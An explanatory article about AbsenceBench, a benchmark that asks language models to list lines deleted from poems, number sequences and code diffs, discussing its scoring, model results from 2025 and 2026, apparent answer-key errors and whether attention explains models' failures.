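# AbsenceBench: testing whether language models notice content missing from documents

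## What AbsenceBench asks a model to do

AbsenceBench is a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with known answers) for large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each problem gives the model a document and a copy with some lines deleted, and the model has to list the deleted lines. In *Absence Bench*, Harvey Yiyun Fu, Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that are very good at finding a piece of text in a long document are also good at noticing when a piece is missing. They found that the models of early 2025 mostly were not good at this.

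### The needle-in-a-haystack test

AbsenceBench started from a test of the opposite skill, Kamradt's *Needle In A Haystack* (2023). The tester hides a stray fact (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and asks the model to retrieve it, then repeats this at other depths and text lengths. The classic needle, which appears in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), is a recommendation that people in San Francisco "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park on a sunny day". At the end, the tester asks the model what the best thing to do in San Francisco is.

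A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the number of tokens in its input is the context length. Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show how GPT-4 did in November 2023 at 15 context lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, with the needle at 15 depths. It did well until the texts got very long, then began to miss needles placed between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1 also got worse as the text grew towards 200,000 tokens. Newer models no longer fail this way. In *HISA* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 retrieves the needle almost perfectly at every length and depth.

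A perfect needle score is weaker evidence than it looks, though. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), 24 model configurations all score at least 99.4% on a needle test with inputs of about 500 tokens, but harder recall tests show clear gaps between models of the same kinds. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* calls this problem "deceptive saturation". Its researchers trained a model further on long texts and tracked both the ordinary needle score and the probability the model assigned to the right answer. That probability kept improving until the model had processed 150 billion tokens, which the needle score did not show.

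The classic needle is also easy to spot because a sentence about sandwiches does not belong in the text around it, and the question names its topic. In AbsenceBench, by contrast, the deleted lines are ordinary lines of the document, and the question gives no hint of what they contained.

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which move information between positions in the text through an operation called attention. At each position, the model computes three vectors (lists of numbers) called the query, the key and the value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of each position it can draw on, converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to compute a weighted sum of the values. If the query is q and the keys are k₁ to kₘ, the weight on position j is exp(q·kⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(q·kᵢ) over all m positions,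 leaving out a scaling factor.

The results in *Physics of Language Models* point to attention as the part of a model that recalls input from more than a few hundred tokens back. Attention suits the needle test because the needle has its own positions, with keys that a query can match. A deleted line has no position in the copy, and so no key there. *AbsenceBench* proposes this as the reason its task is hard.

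### The task

AbsenceBench treats a document as a sequence of n elements, e₁ to eₙ, where each element is a line of text or a number. It makes a copy of the document by removing a subset S of the elements and leaving the rest in order. The prompt contains the full original and the full copy, and the correct answer is S. The omission rate, the share of elements removed, is 10% in the main benchmark.

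The prompt contains everything the model needs. If a line is missing from the copy of a poem, the model can find it by comparing the copy with the original. It doesn't need to know the poem already or guess what the poet would have written next.

Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program can do this in linear time, meaning the work grows in proportion to the length of the document. Starting at the top of both texts, the program compares the current line of the original with the current line of the copy. If they match, it moves down one line in both. If they differ, it records the original's line as missing and moves down in the original only. Suppose the original runs A, B, C, D, E and the copy runs A, B, D, E. The first two lines match, but C differs from D, so the program records C as missing and then compares D with D. Because the copy keeps the original order, the program never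 has to go back, and it finishes after one step per line of the original.

The prompts present the task as an everyday request for help. In the poetry prompt, a student is practising a poem from memory and may have skipped some lines. The prompt gives the complete poem, the student's recitation and the question "What lines did I miss?", in that order, with an instruction to list only the missing lines. The prompt for numbers has the same form. In the code prompt, a developer has edited the history of a set of changes and wants to be sure that none were lost. All three prompts therefore indicate that something may be missing and which of the two texts to check.

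### Poems, numbers and code changes

The poems come from the Gutenberg Poetry Corpus, a collection of verse from the free online library Project Gutenberg. AbsenceBench cuts them to between 100 and 1,000 lines, so at a 10% omission rate a model has between 10 and 100 missing lines to find.

A program generated the 1,200 number sequences, which are in ascending, descending or random order, with steps of 1, 4, 7 or 13 between neighbouring values. In an ascending sequence with steps of 4, a model that sees 12, 16, 24 in the copy could tell that 20 is missing without looking at the original. In a random sequence, the copy shows no such gap, so the model has to compare it with the original.

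The third domain comes from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A pull request is a proposal to change a project's code, and its diff lists the added and deleted lines, with some unchanged lines around them for context. AbsenceBench uses diffs with 10 to 200 changed lines and removes only changed lines that occur once in the diff. Code is full of repeated lines, such as a lone closing bracket, so without this rule it would often be unclear which copy a model's answer referred to.

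The average context length across the benchmark is 5,000 tokens, much shorter than the 128,000 tokens of Kamradt's GPT-4 run. This figure includes both the original and the copy, so the average original accounts for only a little over half of it. The poetry problems are much longer than the others. The dataset card for *AbsenceBench* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, gives file sizes that work out at about 37 kilobytes per poem, 11 per diff and 6 per number sequence (each record holds the original, the copy and the answer).

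### Scoring

Scoring is automatic, and a removed line counts as found only if the model reproduces it exactly as it appears in the original. This avoids a complication of the needle test, in which Kamradt used one language model to grade another's answers.

From the matches comes a score called micro F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the lines a model lists that really are missing. Recall is the share of the missing lines that the model lists. F1 is their harmonic mean, which works out as

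F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

with the result multiplied by 100. "Micro" means pooling these counts over all items before dividing, so a long poem with 100 missing lines weighs ten times as much as a short one with 10. A model's headline figure is the plain average of its scores in the three domains.

Suppose a document has 20 lines and the copy lacks 2 of them. If a model lists one of the missing lines and one line that is still there, it has one correct line, one wrong and one missed, so its F1 is 2/4, or 50%. Without the wrong line, it would have scored 67%. If the model instead lists all 20 lines of the original, its recall is 100%, but 18 of those lines are wrong, so its precision is 10% and its F1 is 4/22, or about 18%.

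If recall were the only measure, a model could score perfectly by copying out the whole document. A milder form of this happens in practice. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent rebuild AbsenceBench from its paper and ran a later model, Claude 4 Sonnet, on it. On the code diffs, the model's answers included 99.91% of the missing lines, but it listed about 13 lines per diff when on average fewer than 4 were missing. Precision was 28.75%, and F1 was only 44.65.

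The F1 score for copying everything also depends on the omission rate. At a rate of p it is 2p/(1 + p), which is 18 out of 100 when a tenth of the lines are missing and 67 when half are. An F1 of 60 would be a fair result in the first case but lower than the score for copying everything in the second, so scores at different omission rates are hard to compare directly.

### How many problems there are

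The paper and the README in its code repository, *AbsenceBench* (2025), both list 4,302 problems in the benchmark, and AbsenceBench's project page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists "4,300+". But the README's breakdown of 1,191 poems, 1,200 number sequences and 887 diffs adds up to 3,278.

The current public release of *AbsenceBench* contains 3,278 problems, the smaller of the two totals. The file metadata on its dataset card show the same three counts, although the card's text repeats the 4,302. Benjelloun and colleagues, who ran the full release, also had 3,278 examples. None of these sources explains the other 1,024. The larger total may be left over from an earlier version of the data, but this is a guess. It is also unclear whether the authors' 2025 scores were computed on exactly the files that are now public.

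### Limits the authors set

Fu and colleagues deliberately kept the test narrow, using three kinds of document at moderate lengths. They tried only two versions of the prompts, included no solved examples, and, because of the cost, did not repeat runs to measure how much scores vary by chance.

Two other limits matter more for what a score means. The first is that AbsenceBench tests only surface omissions, which a line-by-line comparison of two texts would find. In a semantic omission, a text lacks a fact or step it should contain, but no such comparison would reveal the gap. For example, a proof may skip a case, or a report on a drug trial may leave out the side effects. The authors mention missing reasoning steps and missing evidence as examples, and say such omissions matter in grading and code review. They left semantic omissions out because a plain deletion has one undisputed answer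 that a program can check.

AbsenceBench also gives the model the original document. People who ask for comments on a report do not usually attach a complete version, so a reviewer has to know from elsewhere what the report should contain. The authors therefore thought the benchmark's scores might overestimate how well models notice omissions in ordinary use.

AbsenceBench calls its test "merely a necessary bar", meaning that a model that fails it cannot be trusted with harder kinds of omission, but a model that passes may still be unable to handle them. The second claim is surely right, but the first is less certain. Noticing that a proof skips a case takes knowledge of proofs rather than careful comparison of lines, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

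## How models scored, in 2025 and since

The best model that Fu and colleagues tested in 2025 averaged 71.2 out of 100 on AbsenceBench. In a 2026 rerun, a somewhat newer model scored 98.6 on the poems and 100 on the number sequences, but no higher than 44.7 on the code diffs, which are short. The released data suggest that errors in the answer key may explain part of the low code score.

### The 2025 scores

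Fu and colleagues tested 14 models. They ran two of them, Gemini-2.5-flash and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, with and without thinking mode, in which a model writes intermediate reasoning before it answers. The table gives the micro F1 scores of nine of the models.

| Model | Average | Poems | Number sequences | Code diffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash (thinking) | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet (thinking) | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
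| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 63.6 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 26.2 |
| o3-mini (thinking) | 60.7 | 65.0 | 78.1 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 40.2 | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 30.4 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

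Mixtral-8x7B gets a perfect score on the needle test at the same context length, but it scored 4.9 on the poems, well below the 18 or so a model would get by copying out the whole poem. QwQ-32B, the best model with publicly available weights, averaged only 40.5.

The diff scores follow a different pattern from the rest. Scores range from 4.9 to 87.3 on poems, but only from 17.3 to 40.0 on diffs. Gemini-2.5-flash scored highest on poems but lower than GPT-4o on diffs, even though GPT-4o's poem score was less than half as high.

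Fu and colleagues ran each test once and computed no error bars, so small differences in the table mean little. The 1.6-point gap between the top two averages does not show that Gemini was better than Claude. In the abstract of the published version, Fu and colleagues give Claude's 69.6 as the headline figure.

### What raised and lowered the scores

Thinking mode raised Gemini's average score by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7. Fu and colleagues report a relative gain of 7.9%, since the mean of the two models' averages rose from 65.25 to 70.4, or by about 5 points. With thinking on, the models wrote about 8,000 extra tokens per problem, roughly three times the length of the average original document. Gemini wrote the most, and Fu and colleagues suspect that models were rewriting the document in their reasoning to find the gaps. But Claude's poem score was slightly lower with thinking, and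 DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before it answers, averaged only 30.4.

To study the effects of length and omission rate, the team made another set of problems, drawing each document's omission rate at random between 0 and 50%. They ran Claude-3.7-Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-4-Maverick on these problems and fitted a straight line to the scores against context length. Averaged over the three models, the line accounted for 55% of the variation in scores (R²) for poems, 19% for number sequences and 8% for diffs. Longer poems were clearly harder, and length affected scores even below 5,000 tokens. On the needle test, according to the team, length matters only beyond 100,000 tokens.

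Models also scored worse when fewer lines were missing, which surprised the authors. They conjectured that a model can copy out a run of missing lines until it reaches a line that is still in the edited document, but has to start again at each scattered gap. Runs are more common at higher omission rates. If lines are omitted independently with probability p, the average run is 1/(1 − p) lines long, which is 1.1 lines at a rate of 10% and 2 lines at 50%.

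However, some of the effect could come from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a model reading a 100-line poem finds 90% of the missing lines but also lists 5 lines that are still there. With 10 lines missing, its F1 is 18/24, or 75%. With 50 lines missing, it is 90/100, or 90%. The model is no better at noticing omissions in the second case, but its 5 wrong lines are a smaller share of its answer. Fu and colleagues do not separate this effect from the one they propose, so the pattern is only weak evidence for their conjecture.

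The layout of the prompt also affected scores, at least for poems. The default prompt introduces each text with a label, such as "Here is the complete original poem". An alternative version gives the two texts one after the other, then the explanation. With that version, Claude's poem score fell from 78.8 to 66.1, Llama-4-Maverick's from 48.7 to 36.6 and GPT-4.1-mini's from 45.4 to 39.2. On number sequences, Claude lost less than a point and the other two lost 8 to 12. No diff score moved by more than 2.5 points.

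The authors conclude that models find omissions more easily when the instructions come first. But both versions open with the same system prompt (a standing instruction ahead of the user's message), which already describes the task. The alternative version also removes the label between the two texts, so the model has to work out where the poem ends and the recitation begins. This may be the real cause of the drop, and it would explain why scores on the diffs did not fall, since every diff starts with a standard header that marks the boundary.

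### Inserted lines are easier to find

Fu and colleagues built an insertion test and ran three models on it to check whether models find it hard to compare two long texts, whatever the difference between them. The test adds lines to the copy at the same 10% rate instead of removing them, and the model has to list the added lines.

| Model | Poems, insertions | Poems, omissions | Diffs, insertions | Diffs, omissions |
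|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 99.5 | 73.5 | 97.1 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.5 | 30.2 | 92.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.5 | 32.8 | 86.2 | 29.0 |

On average, the models scored 56.9 points higher on insertions than on omissions, but the comparison is not fair. The added lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, and the prompts for both domains told the model that the extra lines were related to Harry Potter. A model can pick such a line out of a poem or a piece of code by its topic, without looking at the original. The diff prompt also still ended by asking for lines missing from the copy. The models did well anyway, presumably because the mention of Harry Potter made the task obvious.

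Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), including three of AbsenceBench's authors, ran a fairer version of the insertion test in *The Text Uncanny Valley*. They added invented clauses to commercial contracts, code changes to diffs and word problems to collections of school mathematics, matching the lengths of the added lines to those already there. They told the models only that the copy might contain lines that were not in the original. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku all found the inserted diff lines almost perfectly. The lowest of their scores on the mathematics was about 95, from Claude 4.5 Haiku. The researchers describe omission scores, by contrast, as far below the maximum.

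Insertions therefore remain easier to detect than omissions without the Harry Potter cue, but the size of the gap is uncertain because some of the new lines may still have stood out. One sample clause names a company, Vantedge Capital, that is unlikely to be a party to the surrounding contract, and one sample diff line begins with an entire file header.

Tong and colleagues mainly studied the effect of broken words. They put spaces inside words, as a bad scan of a document might, at rates from none to a space between every pair of characters. For these three models, omission scores fell as the damage grew, were lowest at middling rates, and partly recovered when every character was separated. They think that models compare normal text word by word and fully broken text character by character, and that neither method works on a mixture. Insertion scores dipped much less. This makes sense if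 finding an omission depends more on matching the two texts exactly, while an inserted line can look out of place on its own.

Thinking mode again gave mixed results. On the contracts, it raised GPT-5.2's omission scores across the range of damage, but it mostly didn't improve Gemini 3.0 Flash's scores and sometimes lowered them.

### The 2026 rerun

In June 2026, AbsenceBench's project page still listed only the original 14 models, with a top score of 71.2. In a newer rerun on the full public release, Benjelloun and colleagues used two test programs written by their coding agent. One used the prompts printed in the AbsenceBench paper, while the other was based on a structured summary of the paper and used a more general prompt. Both tested Claude 4 Sonnet because Claude-3.7-Sonnet was no longer available.

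| Test program | Poems | Number sequences | Code diffs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's prompts | 98.6 | 100 | 44.7 | 81.1 |
| General prompt | 98.6 | 100 | 23.4 | 74.0 |

Unlike the 2025 scores, these have error bars. The 95% intervals for the two diff scores (41.8 to 47.4 and 21.5 to 25.2) do not overlap, so the difference between the programs is not due to chance. If the 2025 diff scores are about as uncertain, the top three (40.0, 39.4 and 38.9) are effectively tied.

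The poem score is 26 points above the 72.7 of Claude-3.7-Sonnet with thinking, but a better model may not account for the whole difference. In the first full run, Claude 4 Sonnet often stopped following the instructions on long prompts. Its F1, pooled across all three domains, was 71.3 under the paper's prompts and 58.6 under the general one. The team then split the problems into batches of 80, checked that each batch had the right number of answers in the right order, and reran batches where necessary. The pooled scores rose to 96.1 and 91.6, so the change in procedure added about 25 to 33 points with the same model. Fu and colleagues describe no checks of this kind, so similar failures to follow instructions might have contributed to some of their low scores.

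Benjelloun and colleagues give Claude 4 Sonnet's settings, including a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, but do not say whether the model could run code during the test. A few lines of code solve the task and would produce a perfect score like the one Claude 4 Sonnet got on 1,200 number sequences. But Claude-3.7-Sonnet scored 96.0 on the sequences in 2025, so a newer model could plausibly have reached 100 without running code.

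Neither this study nor the one by Tong and colleagues tested a model released in 2026. Current models can do at least as well as the scores in these studies, and probably much better.

### Why code diffs stay hard

Length does not explain why the diffs are hard. The average original diff has 1,700 tokens, compared with 4,700 for the average poem, and length had almost no relation to the diff scores in 2025.

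Benjelloun and colleagues attribute the low scores in their rerun to answers that listed too many lines. Under the paper's prompts, these answers listed about 13 lines where the answer key has fewer than 4. Under the general prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet listed 26.1 lines per diff and found 92.6% of the lines in the key. They attribute the difference to wording, since the paper's prompt tells the model to look only at changed lines and ignore the unchanged lines around them.

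That explains the gap between the two programs, but not why there were so many extra lines. If the copy lacks only the lines in the key, no unchanged line is missing, and a model that compares the texts properly should not list one under either prompt. It would be odd for a model that makes almost no mistakes on poems of up to 1,000 lines to add nine wrong lines to a typical diff.

The data on Hugging Face suggest a different explanation. In at least two of the first 19 diffs, numbered 0 to 18, the copy is missing changed lines that the answer key does not list. The copy of diff 6 is missing an added line that opens a comment and an unchanged line that closes one, but the key is empty. The copy of diff 10 is missing the whole first block of changes, but the first line listed in the key comes much later in the file. If a model correctly reported these lines, a scorer using the key would mark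 them wrong.

Two diffs are too few to show how common the problem is, so this is an inference, but a faulty answer key would explain the near-perfect recall and low precision that Claude 4 Sonnet showed in the rerun. It would also explain the longer lists under the general prompt, because some of the lines actually missing from the documents are unchanged ones, and the paper's prompt includes an instruction to ignore those. If every line that Claude 4 Sonnet listed under the paper's prompts was in fact missing, even a flawless model would score only about 45 on the diffs. The 2025 models' best score of 40.0 would then be close to the maximum, and part of the gap between insertions and omissions on diffs would come from the key. The poem and number scores would be unaffected.

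The release also keeps diffs whose keys list no omitted lines, as with diffs 6 and 17. The data record an omission probability of 0.1. If a program drops each eligible line with that probability, diff 17, which has 16 changed lines, would stay complete about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). An empty key is more surprising for diff 6, which has 69 changed lines, even allowing for repeated lines, which the benchmark does not remove. This is another hint that entries have gone missing. Empty keys can only lower a pooled F1 score, because a model gains nothing by correctly listing no lines and is penalized for any line it does list.

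Exact matching may also lower models' scores. Several answers are bare symbols, such as a plus sign followed by a bracket. If a model named a missing function but left out its closing bracket, the scorer would count a missed line, though a person checking the code change would not mind. Diff 5 has two such brackets in its answer key. Since the benchmark removes only lines that occur once, these two presumably differ only in indentation, and a model that got the number of spaces wrong could lose the point. *AbsenceBench* specifies exact matching but doesn't say how it treats spaces. Strict matching may have hurt the 2025 models, but it can't be the main problem in the rerun, where Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced nearly every line in the key under the paper's prompts.

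There is also some evidence that diffs really are harder to compare. As Tong and colleagues put a space after the first character of more words, all three models' diff scores rose steadily. They think long unbroken names like getUserByEmailAndPassword make code difficult, and that the spaces split these names into easier pieces. To find out how much of the low score comes from the answer key, someone could run a line-by-line comparison on all 887 diffs, rebuild the key from the result and rescore the models' saved answers.

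## Why models miss omissions: the attention explanation tested

Fu and colleagues attribute the low scores to attention, which has nothing to draw on where a line is missing. They tested this by putting a visible marker wherever a line was missing. The better of two markers raised scores by about 18 points. But the markers also revealed where to look, so the result does not show that attention was the obstacle. Later scores suggest that models can overcome any difficulty attention causes.

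### The argument

Attention draws on positions in the text, and a deleted line has none in the edited copy. AbsenceBench argues that the model therefore has nothing to attend to at the gap. If that is the problem, a visible marker there should help the model notice the omission.

Nobody disputes the starting point. The doubtful part is whether the lack of a position leaves the model with nothing to go on.

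### When nothing matches

The usual softmax attention weights add up to 1 even if nothing in the text matches the query. Mitra (2019), in *Conflict as an Inverse of Attention in Sequence Relationship*, illustrated this with the phrases "height of tom cruise" and "age of sun". No word in the second phrase matches "height", but at least one of its three words must get a weight of 1/3 or more.

The table shows what happens with some made-up match scores (the dot products of query and key).

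| Case | Scores of the three words | Weights (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| One word matches | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987, 0.007, 0.007 |
| No word matches | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| All three match | 5, 5, 5 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |

The attention weights are the same whether every word matches or none does. A model therefore can't look up "no match" the way it looks up a matching word, and has to infer the lack of a match from what attention returns.

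According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), standard attention has no natural "null" option, so models learn to put spare weight on a "sink", a token whose value is close to zero. Suppose the example has a sink with a score of 3. If one word matches, that word gets 87% of the weight and the sink gets 12%. If no word matches, the sink gets 87%, and the attention output is close to zero. Later layers can use that difference to detect whether any word matched.

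Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require a sink. In the task studied, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this almost without error must put nearly all its attention weight on the opening token at every position except the trigger. In a model with more layers, at least one layer must do so at some position. ReLU attention, a variant whose weights need not add up to 1, can do the task without a sink. Ran-Milo notes that almost the same analysis covers a model that must pick out one particular earlier token and ignore the rest. That task is closer to checking whether a line is in the copy.

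The theory gives some support to AbsenceBench's attention explanation, because softmax attention has no built-in signal for "not found", but it also shows that a model can learn one.

There is evidence of something similar inside a real model. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied features in GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model. Features are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular kinds of text. One feature becomes active at the end of web addresses, but much less so if the word "twitter" has appeared, because "twitter" draws attention away from the start of the address. High activity therefore partly encodes the absence of "twitter". They found such "absence rules" in over a quarter of features, even in the first layer. When they added such suppressing words to the start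 of a text, activity fell further with each copy.

This shows that attention can represent the absence of a particular word that the model learned about in training. AbsenceBench requires more, since any line of a new document could be missing.

### The placeholder experiment

In its placeholder experiment, *AbsenceBench* reran three models on all three domains with a marker in every gap. One marker was the words "missing line" in angle brackets, and the other was a row of ten underscores.

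| Model | Marker | Poems | Number sequences | Code diffs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | None | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 |
| | "Missing line" | 87.4 | 97.7 | 64.9 | 83.3 |
| | Underscores | 85.5 | 97.2 | 61.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | None | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 |
| | "Missing line" | 50.4 | 59.2 | 46.8 | 52.1 |
| | Underscores | 45.9 | 57.3 | 36.5 | 46.5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | None | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 |
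| | "Missing line" | 60.7 | 78.9 | 46.8 | 62.1 |
| | Underscores | 53.9 | 73.0 | 36.5 | 54.5 |

Every score went up. The paper reports an average boost, relative to the starting scores, of 41.9% for the "missing line" marker and 35.7% across both markers. GPT-4.1-mini's average, for example, rose 16.6 points from 35.5, a relative gain of 46.8%. Averaged over the three models, the "missing line" marker added 18.3 points and the underscores added 13.2.

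Llama-4-Maverick gained the most. It scored 62.1 with the marker, slightly higher than o3-mini, which scored 60.7 after generating an average of 9,100 extra tokens of reasoning.

GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-4-Maverick have the same diff scores as each other with both markers (46.8 with one and 36.5 with the other), but different scores without a marker. This looks like a copying error, in which case one model's averages are wrong.

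Claude's score of 64.9 on the diffs is also odd, because even a flawless model could score only about 45 if the public answer key is as faulty as the 2026 rerun suggests. Perhaps the key is better than that, or the experiment used different files. Or perhaps the markers appeared only where the key lists a missing line. That would have shown the model which lines count and raised the diff scores for a reason unrelated to attention. The overall result doesn't depend on the diffs, though, since the "missing line" marker added 20.7 points on the poems alone.

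### What else a placeholder tells the model

A placeholder makes the task easier in several ways. Suppose the original runs A, B, C, D, E and the copy runs A, B, placeholder, D, E. The model only has to find B in the original and write down the next line. This is close to the needle test, because the placeholder gives the model something to search for. Without it, the model has to check every line of the poem to find the gaps. The placeholders also show how many lines are missing, so the model can check whether its list is too short or too long.

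These hints would make the task easier no matter why it was hard. A person comparing two 500-line poems would also do better with the gaps marked, even though people can perceive gaps.

A gap also has a position of sorts. AbsenceBench separates lines with newline characters, so the copy has a newline between B and D with its own key and value, though it looks like every other newline. The placeholder makes the gap stand out, and its wording seems to matter. Underscores fill the gap just as well as the words "missing line", but they helped by 5 points less.

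A fairer experiment would put the same neutral marker between all the lines of both texts. That would give the model extra positions at the gaps without showing where the gaps are.

Many errors also remained after the gaps were marked. GPT-4.1-mini scored 50.4 on the marked poems, but 99.5 when it had to find inserted lines. Marking the gaps closed about 20 points of the original 69-point difference between the two tasks. Some of that difference had nothing to do with gaps, because the Harry Potter cue made the insertion test unusually easy. Still, a model that gets about half of the marked poem task wrong must have some other problem, such as losing its place in a long text.

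### The missing line is still in the prompt

The prompt contains the original as well as the copy, so the missing line has positions and keys in it. The lines around the gap also have new neighbours in the copy. If line C is missing, D comes right after B. When the model reads D in the copy, it can look up D in the original and find that it comes after C there.

Attention could even find a missing line without going through the texts in order. Suppose each line has its own vector, at right angles to all the others. One part of the model averages the five lines of the original, giving each a weight of 0.2. Another part averages the four lines of the copy, giving A, B, D and E a weight of 0.25 each. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves 0.2 for C and −0.05 for each of the others. If the model uses this difference as a query, C is the best match.

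The signal gets weaker as the text gets longer. In a 500-line poem with 50 lines missing, each missing line has a weight of only 0.002. This would fit the finding that longer poems are harder, but there is no evidence that models use this method. The method only shows that attention does not rule out finding missing lines.

The order of the texts may matter more than the gap left by the missing text. In a standard language model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Both prompt versions in AbsenceBench put the original first. When the model processes line C in the original, it has not reached the copy yet, so it can't detect that C is missing. An inserted line appears in the copy, so the model can compare it with the whole original as soon as it reaches that line.

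This could explain part of the difference between insertions and omissions. To find an inserted line that fits its surroundings, a model has to notice that the line has no match in the original. In the fairer insertion test by Tong and colleagues, models did this almost perfectly on code diffs, so they could apparently detect an unmatched line when it was in the second text.

Swapping the texts would be an easy test of this. With the copy first and the original second, a model could look for each line of the original in the copy as it read it, just as it can with insertions. If omission scores then rose to the level of insertion scores, the reading order would be the cause. If they stayed low, the paper's explanation would be more plausible.

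### No one has looked inside the models

*AbsenceBench* infers a problem with attention from models' scores alone, without examining attention weights. Outside researchers can't examine them in Claude or GPT-4.1-mini, which are available only through their makers' services. Llama-4-Maverick's model weights are public, so someone could check where it attends when it reaches a gap. No one appears to have published a study of a model's internals on this benchmark.

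Such measurements can overturn a plausible explanation. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined why small models miscount repeated words in a list. One idea was that attention collapses onto a few of the identical words, so the model never takes in the whole list. The researchers measured how widely attention was spread in five models, in a condition where the models failed and one where they succeeded. The spread was nearly the same in both, which ruled out the collapse. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was 2.17 when the model failed and 2.13 when it succeeded (higher means wider). This result doesn't bear directly on AbsenceBench, but the attention explanation there has not been tested in this way.

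### Limits of the attention explanation

In the 2026 rerun by Benjelloun and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet made almost no mistakes on the poems and none on the number sequences. This suggests that Transformers can detect omissions, since better training would not help much if they couldn't. The model usually can't have found the omissions by writing the poem out again, because answers were limited to 4,096 tokens and the average poem is longer than that.

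Claude 4 Sonnet may have run code, and Anthropic does not publish the details of its models' architecture. But if the model is an ordinary Transformer and answered without tools, then the Transformer architecture does not inherently prevent models from noticing omissions, at least in documents of this length.

*AbsenceBench* states the attention explanation more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract of the published version, Fu and colleagues still call the problem a "fundamental limitation", but they also write that attention "cannot easily attend" to gaps, which leaves room for models to learn. In the discussion section, they call the explanation "an initial hypothesis" and say the lack of anything to attend to is "at least one aspect of this problem". They also ask for studies of how models do the task internally.

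This weaker version is reasonable. Attention can focus on an inserted line, but to detect an omission the model has to compare two texts. That extra step could make omissions harder, though not impossible, for a Transformer to detect, and it would explain why they stayed harder than insertions in the later tests by Tong and colleagues. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that models need a new architecture to solve the problem, though a different mechanism might still help. Mitra gave an older type of network a second kind of attention that puts high weights on words that differ, and the network's accuracy at spotting duplicate questions rose from 80.5% to 84.5%.

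### Other explanations

Models might also do badly because they lose their place when comparing two long texts, because they struggle to produce a complete list, or because they have had little training on this kind of task. The table lists the results to expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | If more lines are missing | In thinking mode | For inserted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to attend to at a gap | Little change | Better, since writing a line down gives it a position | Easier than omissions |
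| Losing the place in two long texts | Worse, if the model matches lines by position | Better, since the model can write the texts side by side | About as hard as omissions |
| Trouble producing a complete list | Worse, since the list is longer | Better, if the model checks its list | About as hard as omissions |
| Too little training on the task | No clear prediction | Depends on the methods the model has learned | Depends on the training |
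| What the authors found | Better | Gemini gained 7.6 points and Claude 2.7 | Much easier than omissions |

No explanation fits all of these results neatly. The omission-rate result is weak evidence because it may come partly from how F1 is calculated. AbsenceBench's explanation of that result, based on runs of missing lines, adds to the attention argument and does not follow from it. Thinking mode should have helped under most of these explanations, but it slightly lowered Claude's score on the poems.

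Models find added lines easily, even though an added line misaligns the two texts just as a deleted one does. This counts against the idea that models miss deletions because they lose their place. But the added lines may look odd, which would let models find them without comparing the texts. Models losing their place could still explain why so many errors remained on the marked poems.

Some independent evidence suggests that models have trouble with long lists. *Attention Overflow* (Sileo, 2025) asked models to suggest items missing from a list, such as the missing numbers in a shuffled range or further films for a viewer. With about 100 items in the list, the leading models of mid-2024 began to suggest items that were already there. Sileo attributes this to the model having to attend to every item at once to avoid repeating one. AbsenceBench's poems are at least that long, and naming a line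 that is still in the copy is a similar mistake. This explanation is also based on attention, but it attributes the mistakes to having too many items to attend to.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed sets of acceptable answers with two members missing, and recovered only 10 to 15% of the missing answers. Reluctance to add answers doesn't explain this, since they suggested about 1.1 additions per set even when nothing was missing. But they had no original to compare with and had to think of the missing answers themselves, while a model in AbsenceBench can copy each answer from the prompt. In the insertion test, models produced lists of about the same length almost perfectly, so writing a long list can't be the main difficulty.

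Lack of training on tasks like AbsenceBench is the explanation that best fits the later scores. The 2025 poem scores varied widely even though nearly all the models rely on attention, and Claude 4 Sonnet later came close to a perfect score. However, this explanation would fit almost any scores, and the companies do not say whether they trained their models on such tasks.

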